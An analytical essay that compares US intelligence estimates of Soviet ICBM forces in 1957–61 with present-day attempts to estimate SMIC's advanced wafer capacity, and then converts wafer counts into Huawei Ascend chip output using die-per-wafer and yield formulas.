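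The number of missiles a Soviet planner would need depended heavily on how well the missile performed. To attack American bomber bases, command centres and unprotected missile sites in mid-1961, the planner would need 225 missiles on launchers with the best performance that the evidence allowed, and 470 with the worst. Adding protected missile sites and naval bases raised the figures to 480 and 1,340. For 50 per cent assurance against this longer list of targets, the planner would need only a third as many.

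The agencies could not choose a forecast from numbers that varied so widely. They did rule out 480 missiles by mid-1961, because that would take a crash programme and they saw no sign of one. They based their forecast for the smaller programme they thought likely on production. They assumed that one large assembly plant was already operating and would reach a peak of 15 missiles a month, and that construction crews would finish up to nine launchers a month. In a second version, another plant began deliveries six to nine months after the first.

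| | One assembly plant | Two assembly plants |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles produced by mid-1961 | 230 | 350 |
| Missiles with operational units, mid-1961 | 175 | 270 |
| Missiles on launchers, mid-1961 | 140 | 200 |
| Missiles on launchers, mid-1963 | 350 | 450 |

The two figures for missiles on launchers in mid-1961 became the agencies' estimate of 140 to 200, so the range covered only the difference between one hypothetical factory and two. It did not allow for a factory that worked mainly for the test and space programmes. The agencies acknowledged that they had also made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although such delays were usual in programmes of this kind. They estimated that if the first ten missiles had been ready three months earlier, 25 to 50 more could have been on launchers by mid-1961.

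An annex explained the production schedule. The estimators assumed that the plant had been making three missiles a month for tests and would need a year to reach 15 a month. To judge how quickly other plants might join in, they looked at the Badger medium bomber. Production of the Badger had started at Kazan in August 1953, at Kuybyshev in June 1954 and at Voronezh in January 1955, and each plant had taken 8 to 14 months to reach its peak. This was a sensible use of Soviet experience, but Moscow had decided to build the Badger in very large numbers, and the agencies were trying to find out whether it had made a similar decision about this missile.

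The annex's cost estimates again pointed to launchers, rather than the factory, as the binding constraint. Missiles accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the initial cost of an operational force, while each protected launcher and its equipment cost $11 million to $12 million. To have 200 launchers by mid-1961, the Soviet Union would need up to 100 under construction at once in late 1960. It could still afford the whole programme, which would cost less than 1 per cent of its national output.

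The Air Force accepted all this but disagreed about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 185 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 and 640 by mid-1963. He noted that the agencies generally agreed that the Soviet Union could build such a force. His figure for mid-1961 was within the majority's range, but his figure for mid-1963 was at least 190 higher than theirs.

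The calculation of Soviet needs seems to have had little effect on the forecast. In an advance copy of the conclusions of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies thought a Soviet planner would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be very sure of damaging the bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The final version changed this to 225 or 470 for almost the same targets, but the forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 in both.

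### The search for the production line

Two months later a working group of the Guided Missile and Astronautics Intelligence Committee reported on its search for evidence of the factories that the agencies had assumed. The group included specialists from the Air Force, the Army, the Navy, the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. They found nothing about production that they judged to justify changing the current estimates, and nothing that bore directly on how large the programme was or how fast it would grow. The forecast of 140 to 200 therefore stayed in place, although the search had found no support for its size.

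The group could not identify a factory for series production, but it argued that at least one must exist. Soviet crews had fired eight ICBMs from August 1957 to the end of 1958, then 22 in the following 15 months, including three in each of three months. The group thought this pace implied an output of at least three missiles a month and was too fast for a development workshop to keep up. A lull in firings in the second half of 1958 may have been when workers were preparing the new factory.

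This was a good argument that production had begun, but it set only a minimum for the number of missiles built. In three American missile programmes, the number built had settled by the third year at about two and a half times the number fired. At that ratio, the 30 Soviet firings would have implied about 75 missiles. The group declined to apply the ratio because the American programmes differed greatly from one another and Soviet plans might differ from all of them.

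The group's other clues were less direct:

- **Flights by transport aircraft.** Traffic between Moscow and the test range fell from about 650 flights in 1958 to 450 in 1959, the busiest year for tests. This might have meant that a factory elsewhere had taken over from the Moscow design centre. Among other cities, Kuybyshev on the Volga had the most flights, with about 240 in three years.
- **Long railway wagons.** Analysts found 27 wagons about 80 feet long in photographs of the test range from 1959, and 15 similar ones at two aircraft plants in Kuybyshev. They could not tell whether these carried missiles or passengers.
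- **Markings on an exhibit.** The Soviet Union had shown a Lunik space vehicle in New York and Mexico City. From its markings, the group concluded that Plant No. 8 in Sverdlovsk had probably made the last stage, and that this was the fifth one.
- **Khrushchev's speeches.** The group studied the tense of his verbs. In November 1958 he had said that production "has been successfully set up", which it took to mean that the factory was ready but had not yet delivered anything.

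The group also explained why it could not simply measure a factory. Herbert York and Jerome Wiesner, two scientists who worked for the Gaither panel, a group that advised President Eisenhower on defence in 1957, reportedly made an estimate of this kind from the floor space of Soviet plants. By the working group's account, anyone who tries this has to make assumptions about:

- the size and design of the missile
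- how much of the site is offices
- how many parts the plant makes itself and how many it buys
- how workers assemble and test the missile
- how long each missile spends in the plant

A missile plant's monthly output depends partly on how long each missile stays there. Output equals the number of missiles in the plant at once, multiplied by the working days in a month and divided by the working days each missile spends there. An American Atlas took 87 working days from the start of structural assembly to final acceptance. At that pace, a plant with room for 60 missiles that works 22 days a month can deliver about 15 a month. It can deliver nearly 18 if each missile takes 75 days, as the fastest of three American types did, or 12 if each takes 110 days, as the Titan did.

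The group thought analysts could make a reasonably accurate estimate only if they knew the missile's general shape and could identify and measure the final assembly area. The analysts knew neither the shape nor the plant. Even with both, the group wrote, the estimate would be an upper limit on what the plant could make.

### Three programmes from the same evidence

The agencies were more candid in August 1960, when they wrote in NIE 11-8-60, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that they had no direct evidence of the current or planned rate of ICBM production. They also had no evidence of troops training with the missile. They had stopped basing the forecast on calculations of Soviet needs, because small changes in the assumptions changed the result too much. Instead, they relied on Soviet strategic ideas, the usual practices of Soviet arms factories and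 their "sense of the tempo" of the programme.

They could no longer agree on a range. Instead they drew up three illustrative programmes, A, B and C, and each agency chose the one that it found most likely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the figures that resulted:

| | Missiles on launchers, mid-1961 | Missiles on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
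| Army and Navy (programme C) | 50 | 200 |
| CIA (programme A) | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force (programme B) | 200 | 700 |

The State Department's and the Joint Staff's estimates fell between those of the CIA and the Air Force. The highest estimate for mid-1961 was four times the lowest, although all the agencies had the same evidence.

Nobody doubted that Soviet industry could build the largest of the three forces, so disagreement about factory capacity cannot explain this difference. The Air Force again argued from Soviet aims, believing that Soviet leaders would want enough missiles either to force their will on the United States or to destroy it as a world power.

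The Army based its argument on the failed searches. Its intelligence chief saw no evidence that the Soviet Union had made more missiles than its test programme needed. In a footnote, he objected that the other agencies dismissed much of the direct evidence as insufficient when it pointed to a small force, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, and he reached this view before any satellite had photographed a Soviet launch site.

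### The method of June 1961

By May 1961 the CIA had lowered its own estimate for mid-1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100. In June the agencies adopted this range in NIE 11-8-61, with several dissents, and explained in an annex how they had reached it.

The agencies began with the test range, where Soviet workers had recently built a pair of launch pads that were simpler than the larger original. The agencies could not tell which design was the model for the first operational sites. If it was the original, deployment could have begun in early 1960, but if it was the simpler one, the Soviet Union could have deployed very little before 1961.

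The agencies next considered production. A single large factory could make 10 to 15 missiles a month after about 18 months of preparation, and would have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961. After tests, space launches and similar uses, 125 to 200 would remain for military units. That was roughly what a force of 50 to 100 launchers would need, and the agencies thought Soviet industry could make many more missiles if necessary. They concluded that once a production line was running well, production was no longer a "pace-setting factor".

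The agencies therefore concentrated on launch sites. They estimated that a complex would take 18 to 24 months to build and would typically have four or six launchers. Analysts had examined about 100 suspected areas, rejected most of them and kept about a dozen under study. The agencies believed that at least two to four complexes were already operational, and their best evidence concerned Plesetsk, in the forests of the north-west, and Polyarnyy Ural.

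Two to four complexes with four to six launchers each would have 8 to 24 launchers, but the agencies estimated 50 to 100 launchers in 10 to 15 complexes. They justified the higher figure by their sense of the programme's pace and their judgment of how much their coverage had probably missed. Most of the launchers in the estimate were therefore assumed to be at sites that nobody had found.

For later years the agencies added 50 to 100 launchers a year, which gave 200 to 400 by mid-1964. To work back from launchers to missiles produced, they assumed three missiles for every two launchers, two months' production on its way to the units, and half as many again for tests, training and space flights. On these assumptions, the factory would have made about 260 missiles for a force of 100 launchers. This reversed the agencies' method of early 1960, when they had estimated the force from an assumed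 factory.

The dissenters interpreted the missing evidence in opposite ways. The Army and the Navy pointed out that the missile weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as an Atlas, and needed railway lines and large stocks of fuel that crews could not store in the missile. They thought US intelligence would have noticed any substantial effort to build launchers for it, and put the force at "a few". The Air Force blamed Soviet secrecy and gaps in coverage, and estimated at least 120 launchers, rising to 1,450 by mid-1966. Its intelligence chief wrote that if some of his suspected sites proved to be mistakes, analysts would undoubtedly find others to replace them, and under that assumption failed searches could not lower his estimate.

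The State Department, by contrast, wanted the agencies to publish both the probable force and the largest force that the evidence could not rule out, which it put at 200 launchers. Policymakers could then have seen which number was possible and which the agencies judged probable. The estimates of 1957 and 1958 had made that distinction only in footnotes.

The estimators derived only one set of these forecasts, the 140 and 200 of February 1960, strictly from factory capacity, and even then they had imagined the factories. In 1957 and 1958 they started with an arbitrary number, and in August 1960 and June 1961 with a view of Soviet aims and the pace of the programme. For those forecasts they used industrial capacity mainly to check that the number was possible. For a country as large as the Soviet Union it nearly always was, so the check ruled out very little. It did help with timing, because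 factories needed time to reach their peak rate and crews needed more than a few months to finish a launch complex.

### What satellites and a spy changed

On 21 September 1961 the agencies replaced the June figures. In NIE 11-8/1-61 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers that could fire missiles at the United States, and they did not expect a marked increase in the months immediately ahead. According to Bird and Bird, every agency except the Air Force eventually joined the consensus.

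The main new evidence came from Corona, a series of American satellites that photographed the Soviet Union and returned the film to earth in capsules. The first film came back in August 1960, three months after the last U-2 flight over Soviet territory. By the summer of 1961 analysts had enough photographs to check many of the suspected areas, and they found no ICBM launchers in most of them.

Photographs were more useful for forecasting missiles than they had been for bombers. A launch complex took up to two years to build and covered many square miles, so analysts who saw little construction in 1961 could expect few new launchers in 1962.

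Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began secretly meeting American and British officers in April 1961. He told them that Khrushchev was exaggerating and that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs. A footnote in the CIA's June estimate very probably reflects his reports, although it does not name him. It says that senior Soviet officers had described hundreds of ICBMs as only "idle talk" for the present, but had said the country would acquire such a force in time. The agencies did not let this report override their other reasoning. Penkovsky could repeat what well-placed officers told him, but he could not show that a particular place had no launchers, as photographs could.

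The four operational pads were at Plesetsk. The Soviet Union could also have fired missiles in wartime from two pads at the test range, which made six pads at most. The September estimate was therefore still somewhat too high, and the June range had been at least eight times too high.

| Estimate | Figure for about mid-1961 | How the agencies reached it |
|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 (December 1957) | 500 missiles, between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | an arbitrary mark, tested for feasibility |
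| NIE 11-5-58 (1958) | 500 missiles in 1961 or 1962 | the same mark, as a measure of capacity |
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | 140–200 on launchers | one or two assumed factories |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | 50, 150 or 200 on launchers | three illustrative programmes |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | 50–100 launchers | a few suspected sites, plus an allowance for unseen ones |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | 10–25 launchers | mainly satellite photographs |

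The Army and the Navy had come closest in June with their estimate of "a few", although they doubted that Plesetsk was an operational site. The majority had been right about Plesetsk but assumed there were many more sites like it.

The working group had also nearly identified the right factory. Plant No. 1 in Kuybyshev, which had earlier built Badger bombers, was making the missile, and it was one of the two plants where analysts had noticed the long railway wagons. Being certain of this in 1960 would probably not have improved their forecasts, because a plant of that size could easily have supplied the forces they were predicting. Most of its rockets went to tests and space launches, so here too the agencies had misjudged allocation.

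Soviet leaders decided to build only a few launchers for a missile that was too large and took too long to prepare, and to wait for a smaller one whose fuel could stay in its tanks. They had made a similar choice about the Bison bomber.

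## How many advanced wafers can SMIC make, and how does anyone know?

Analysts of Chinese chips have more to work with than the American analysts who, in 1960, had to imagine the factory that built Soviet missiles. They know which company makes most of China's advanced wafers, in which cities, and how much it spends, yet they still disagree by a factor of more than two about how many it makes. At the start of 2026, one widely quoted estimate put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 advanced wafers a month, while another put the output of all China below 20,000. Differences in definition explain less of this gap than one might expect.

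### The published figures

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gives the higher estimate. It puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure for that date.

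The lower estimate comes from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei reported in February 2026 that China wanted to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one to two years. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* says Nikkei had two unnamed sources, one of whom spoke of adding a further 500,000 by 2030.

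The investment bank UBS uses a broader category, which the Tom's Hardware article *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* describes as 22 nm or 28 nm and below. UBS wrote that the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs (chip factories) could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware read these figures as total capacity and inferred that SMIC's 7 nm lines make far fewer than 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

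But UBS may have meant the capacity added each year. It also mentioned a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. If the figures are yearly additions, China would have added 80,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026 and would be at least halfway to that target. If they are totals, capacity would have to almost triple in 2027 alone. The first reading seems more likely, and if it is right, the UBS figures do not support a low estimate for SMIC.

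| Estimate | Date | Wafers a month | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) | September 2025 | 45,000 by end-2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below |
| CSIS (in Wccftech) | 2025 | 50,000 by end-2025 | SMIC's target for 7 nm |
| Nikkei (in TrendForce) | February 2026 | under 20,000, with an aim of 100,000 in one to two years | output of all Chinese makers at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm |
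| UBS (in Tom's Hardware) | early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | several fabs at 22/28 nm and below, as totals or yearly additions |

The industry association SEMI put global capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected 1.4 million in 2028, according to SMM's *SEMI: Semiconductor capacity will exceed 10 million wafers by 2028*. SMIC would have had only about 5 per cent of the 2024 total by SemiAnalysis's figure, and all of China would have had little more than 2 per cent by Nikkei's. The extra 500,000 wafers a month for 2030 would equal more than a third of the world capacity that SEMI expects in 2028.

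### What SMIC reports and what it leaves out

For the second quarter of 2026, SMIC (2026) reported revenue of $3.0 billion, capital spending of $1.84 billion and monthly capacity of 1,096,500 8-inch-equivalent wafers. It calculated utilisation of 93.7 per cent by dividing all the wafers it finished in the quarter by its estimated quarterly capacity.

In the third quarter, SMIC's capacity rose to 1,116,800 8-inch wafers a month, utilisation rose to 97.3 per cent and revenue was $3.19 billion, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). SMIC counts one 12-inch wafer as 2.25 8-inch wafers, so that capacity equals about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. One of Nikkei's sources mentioned 500,000 advanced wafers for 2030, which would be about equal to SMIC's current capacity for all kinds of chips.

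SMIC breaks down its sales by region, wafer size and type of end product, but not by manufacturing process, which would settle most of the argument over how many advanced wafers it makes. Its 12-inch wafers brought in 78.9 per cent of wafer revenue in the third quarter, but these include many older and simpler chips. TSMC does report revenue by process. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that TSMC earned 74 per cent of its 2025 wafer revenue from processes at 7 nm and below.

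SMIC's managers often say that AI is driving their growth, but they mostly mean chips other than AI processors. Ma reported that in November the co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, named power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers as the AI-related products whose sales had beaten expectations. On the August earnings call, managers said that one rack of 72 AI processors can need more than 16,000 power components, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag* (2026). SMIC can therefore earn a good deal from the AI boom without making any more AI processors.

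Shipments can also be a misleading measure of capacity growth. SMIC shipped 14.4 per cent more wafers in the second quarter than in the first, although its capacity grew by only 1.7 per cent. Its managers explained that customers wanted wafers urgently, so SMIC had concentrated on those that were nearly finished and slowed down some new ones.

### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

Two of the differences in definition make the gap harder to explain, because both should have raised Nikkei's figure relative to SemiAnalysis's. Nikkei counted all Chinese makers, while SemiAnalysis counted only SMIC. Nikkei also described 10 nm chips as advanced.

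The process names cause some confusion but probably do not affect these two totals. Nikkei reported that some people call SMIC's newest technology "5-nanometer-like", while *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) classes the newest version, N+3, as a 7 nm process. Either way, it falls within "7 nm and below". Which process SMIC uses matters more for AI chips. The research firm TechInsights found in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC uses N+3 for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, but judged the process unsuitable for the much larger chips that data centres need. Some of SMIC's advanced wafers are therefore unlikely to become AI chips.

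The most promising explanation is that SemiAnalysis estimated capacity and Nikkei reported output. Both could be right if more than half of SMIC's advanced lines were idle, which can be roughly tested with SMIC's own figures. At the end of 2025, SMIC had capacity for 1.06 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month and used 95.7 per cent of it, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. That is equivalent to a capacity of about 471,000 12-inch wafers a month and an output of about 451,000.

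If advanced wafers made up 45,000 of SMIC's monthly capacity but only 20,000 of its output, its older lines would have had to produce 431,000 wafers a month, or 101 per cent of their 426,000 capacity. A foundry can exceed its capacity for a while, but SMIC's managers say they keep about 5 per cent free for research and development. The total SMIC reported is therefore unlikely to have included idle capacity for 25,000 advanced wafers a month.

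But that total could have left out the idle lines. SMIC's managers said in August that it typically takes about 16 months to build a line, introduce a product and get the customer's approval. If SMIC leaves a line out of its reported capacity until late in that process, an outsider who counts installed machines will get a higher number.

Some of the machines SMIC has bought may not yet be part of a complete production line. Zhao told investors early in 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the machines might not go into production that year.

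The rest of the gap is real disagreement, and neither side has published enough to resolve it. SemiAnalysis made its estimate in September 2025 for a date more than three months ahead, and SMIC may have fallen behind that forecast. Nikkei relied on two people who may have been counting fewer production lines. Given Zhao's remarks, the 45,000 figure is better understood as an estimate of installed capacity, and SMIC was probably making fewer advanced wafers than that at the start of 2026.

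SMIC's growth plans can also be used to check the forecasts. Zhao expected the company to add capacity for about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month during 2026, across all processes, and it had added about 25,000 by the end of September. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the year requires 15,000 of the 40,000 to be advanced, which is plausible for a company under pressure to make AI chips. The national aim of 100,000 within two years requires more than 80,000 additional advanced wafers, which would take all of SMIC's growth for two years at the 2026 rate. The aim is therefore realistic only if other companies contribute a large share or SMIC expands much faster.

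### Counting the machines

A chip factory makes a chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine called a scanner projects a pattern onto the wafer, so every wafer has to go through the scanners many times. An analyst who knows how many scanners a factory has can estimate its capacity:

**Wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer**

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a worked example for the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. One machine exposes about 160 wafers an hour and runs 84 per cent of the time, and each wafer needs about 20 exposures. Each machine can therefore process about 59,000 wafers a year (160 × 8,760 hours × 0.84 ÷ 20), or about 4,900 a month.

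SMIC cannot buy EUV machines because export restrictions prevent their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, from selling them to China. SMIC instead uses immersion scanners, an older type whose longer wavelength of light cannot print such fine patterns in one exposure. ASML lists the resolution of one such machine, the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, as 38 nm. To print finer details, a chipmaker can divide one layer's pattern between two or more masks and expose the wafer once through each. Every additional exposure takes scanner time that could have been used for another wafer.

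The table below keeps the throughput and running time from the EUV example and changes only the number of exposures. The exposure counts after the first row are invented, and a real chip also has coarser layers, so the results are not an estimate of how many scanners SMIC has.

| Exposures per wafer | Wafers a month per scanner | Scanners needed for 20,000 wafers a month | Scanners needed for 45,000 |
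|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (20 layers, one exposure each) | 4,900 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 (10 of the layers need two) | 3,270 | 7 | 14 |
| 50 (10 of the layers need four) | 1,960 | 11 | 23 |

Ten scanners could process about 49,000 wafers a month if each wafer needs 20 exposures, but fewer than 20,000 if each needs 50. Different assumptions about exposures could therefore explain the whole gap between the SemiAnalysis and Nikkei estimates, even if both estimates used the same number of scanners.

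Repeated exposures also reduce the number of good chips by adding defects, and ASML is not allowed to sell China the machines that align successive exposures most accurately, as heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* explains. An analysis on the industry site SemiWiki argues that going below 7 nm without EUV requires increasingly complex patterning at rapidly rising cost. If SMIC moves lines from its earlier 7 nm processes to N+3, it will therefore probably get fewer wafers from the same scanners.

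The number of scanners is hard to establish. According to TrendForce, Chinese chipmakers bought most of the ASML machines they use for advanced processors either before the export controls or second-hand from other countries. Some lines use machines from the Japanese company Nikon instead, a supply-chain executive told Nikkei in *Can China build its own ASML?*, so ASML's sales do not include every scanner.

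Even a complete list of scanners would not show what each one was used to make. Patel and colleagues write that ASML's NXT:1980 series can make 7 nm-class chips and that ASML may still sell it to China, even to some SMIC plants. ASML describes the NXT:1980Fi as a machine for both advanced and mature processes. A scanner in Shanghai could be used to make phone processors or simple controllers, so analysts have to estimate how the scanners are allocated, just as they had to estimate allocation at Soviet aircraft plants.

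Chinese scanners have not yet changed the count much. SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng since September 2025 and aims to use it on production lines from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, and the Financial Times compared the design to a 2008 ASML model. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says that Chinese logic and memory makers already use its scanners in mass production. These are dry scanners, which print coarser patterns, so they could at most handle the simpler layers and free SMIC's immersion scanners for the difficult ones.

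A scanner count gives only an upper limit on output, because a production line also needs machines to deposit and etch material. CSIS reported that SMIC had overcome a key bottleneck at 7 nm by acquiring American deposition equipment and other tools. If a shortage of such equipment is limiting output, extra scanners won't raise it until the equipment arrives.

### Buildings, spending and revenue

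Analysts can also add up the capacity of SMIC's announced factory phases, which gives a reasonable idea of how large the company could become and roughly when. Yuan reports in *China's top chipmaker SMIC expects 340,000 12-inch wafers capacity* that SMIC once told investors new lines in Shenzhen, Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin would provide 340,000 12-inch wafers of capacity (this must be a monthly figure) over five to seven years.

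Analysts can learn much less from buildings about the type of chip made inside. SemiAnalysis places SMIC's advanced lines in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, where the company also makes older chips, and Nikkei reported that SMIC was expanding plants in Beijing for both 7 nm and 14 nm. The CIA had a similar problem with the new buildings at Plant 23 in Moscow.

Analysts can also estimate capacity from capital spending, by multiplying the amount spent by the share that went to advanced lines and dividing the result by the cost per unit of capacity. SMIC publishes neither the share nor the cost, so the values for both in this example are invented. SMIC spent $8.1 billion in 2025. If half of that went to advanced lines, and capacity for 1,000 advanced wafers a month cost $250 million, SMIC would have bought capacity for about 16,000 wafers a month. If the share was a quarter, it would have bought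 capacity for about 8,000.

The timing is also uncertain. With a delay of about 16 months between building a line and supplying customers, much of the 2025 spending would affect output only in 2026 or 2027, and stockpiled machines could take longer.

SMIC also invests in associated companies, and its capital spending figures exclude that money. It invested $958 million in them in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.31 billion in the third, and 凤凰网 noted that SMIC had not named the recipients of the third-quarter money. An estimate based on capital spending alone would miss any factory this money paid for, though the payments are not evidence of hidden factories, since some of SMIC's associates are investment funds.

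Analysts could work out how many advanced wafers SMIC sells from its revenue if they knew the price. SMIC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.49 billion. At a hypothetical price of $10,000 per wafer, selling 20,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $600 million a quarter, about a quarter of that revenue, while selling 45,000 would bring in $1.35 billion, more than half. SMIC's published sales figures are consistent with both scenarios.

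Average prices do not help much, because they can rise when SMIC charges more for the same wafers as well as when it makes a larger share of advanced chips. SMIC earned about 11 per cent more per wafer in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but it had raised prices on its scarcest capacity since February. In August its managers said that higher prices had done more for profit margins than changes in the mix of products.

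### Hua Hong and the fabs linked to Huawei

In February 2026, SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Later that year, Reuters reported that the Hua Hong group, which owns China's second-largest foundry business, could also make them. Its contract chipmaking unit, Huali, planned to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The Chinese AI chip designer Biren intends to use Huali's line, which Huawei reportedly helped to develop. According to heise, Hua Hong may have adopted SMIC's process and probably also relies on older ASML scanners.

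Several thousand wafers a month from Hua Hong would add perhaps a tenth to SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity, or a quarter or more to the lower total that Nikkei reported. If Nikkei's figure is right, Hua Hong already makes a significant difference to the national count.

Huawei's own fabs could matter much more, but outsiders know less about them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes two dedicated plants of unclear ownership that could exceed the current output of comparable SMIC lines once fully running. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and operates a group of fabs through a network of related companies. In September 2025 they cited reports that these fabs' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026, but wrote that SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips.

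SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022. SMIC's total capital spending in 2024 was about the same. If the estimate is right, Huawei is buying enough to become a major manufacturer. But it also buys machines to take apart and copy, and its fabs make or are meant to make several kinds of chip, so spending alone doesn't establish how many advanced wafers it can make.

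The companies Nikkei named seem to be at an early stage. PengXinWei, in southern China, is a base for Huawei's chip development and pilot production, and Dongguan Guangmao aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. The reports give no monthly output for either.

Unclear ownership also makes a national total harder to calculate. Huawei reportedly runs some of its plants with SMIC, so analysts may count the same production line twice if they add separate figures for the two companies, or miss it if they rely on SMIC's accounts.

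## How is a number of wafers turned into a number of AI chips?

Ten thousand SMIC wafers a month could produce about 1.3 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in a year, or half that many, depending on how many defects each wafer has. SMIC does not publish its defect rate or say how many of its advanced wafers go to AI chips, so outsiders have to guess both.

The full calculation is:

**Chips a year = advanced wafers a month × 12 × share given to the chip × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip**

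The 910C and its successor, the 950, each contain two processor dies.

### From wafers to working dies

SMIC's advanced wafers are 300 mm across. Rectangular dies do not fit neatly round the edge of a disc, so engineers estimate the number of whole dies with this formula, where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die:

**Dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)**

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term, which allows for incomplete dies at the edge, is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. Epoch AI puts each 910C die at about 665 mm². A wafer would hold 106 of these by area alone, but subtracting about 26 for incomplete dies leaves 80. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that Morgan Stanley's analysts used 78 for the same die. The formula gives 143 for the 950's dies,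 which are about 400 mm² each.

The simplest model of yield is:

**Y = e^(−A·D)**

D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, so A·D is the average number on one die. If defects fall at random, e^(−A·D) is the chance that a die has none. With an assumed D of 0.2, 910C dies have 1.33 fatal defects on average, and 26 per cent have none. The smaller 950 dies have 0.8 on average, and 45 per cent have none.

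| | 910C (two 665 mm² dies) | 950 (two 400 mm² dies) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at D = 0.2 | 26% | 45% |
| Working dies per wafer | 21 | 64 |
| **Chips a year from 10,000 wafers a month** | **1.3 million** | **3.9 million** |
| Yield at D = 0.3 | 14% | 30% |
| Working dies per wafer | 11 | 43 |
| **Chips a year from 10,000 wafers a month** | **0.65 million** | **2.6 million** |

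When D rises by half, output of the 910C falls by half and output of the 950 falls by a third. Epoch AI uses the same model in an example where 70 per cent of 137 mm² phone dies work, which means 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would. That corresponds to a D of about 0.26, between the two values in the table.

A count of chips also exaggerates the advantage of the 950, because each one is less powerful than a 910C. Epoch AI expresses a chip's computing power as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. By that method, a 950 is worth about half an H100, and a 910C about 0.8 if it reaches the peak speed that TechNode reports. At a D of 0.2, the same wafers would give three times as many 950s as 910Cs, but only about twice as much computing power.

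### Why the 950 has smaller dies

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield. The 950 depends on SMIC much more than the 910C did, and SMIC's manufacturing process is less mature than TSMC's.

At a defect density of 0.2 per cm², a wafer of single 800 mm² dies would provide about 13 working chips. If Huawei splits the circuitry between two 400 mm² dies, the wafer would provide enough for 32, because each defect spoils 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800. This works only if Huawei tests the dies before joining them, and the joining can itself fail. TechInsights argues more generally in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies with advanced packaging would let Chinese companies reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

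The table assumes the same defect density for both chips, so it probably overstates the 950's yield. SMIC makes Huawei's 950PR, the first version of the chip, on the newer N+3 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), analysts estimated that yields on N+3 and its planned successor, N+4, were about 20 per cent because both need many repeated exposures. They regarded the older N+2 as China's most stable advanced process.

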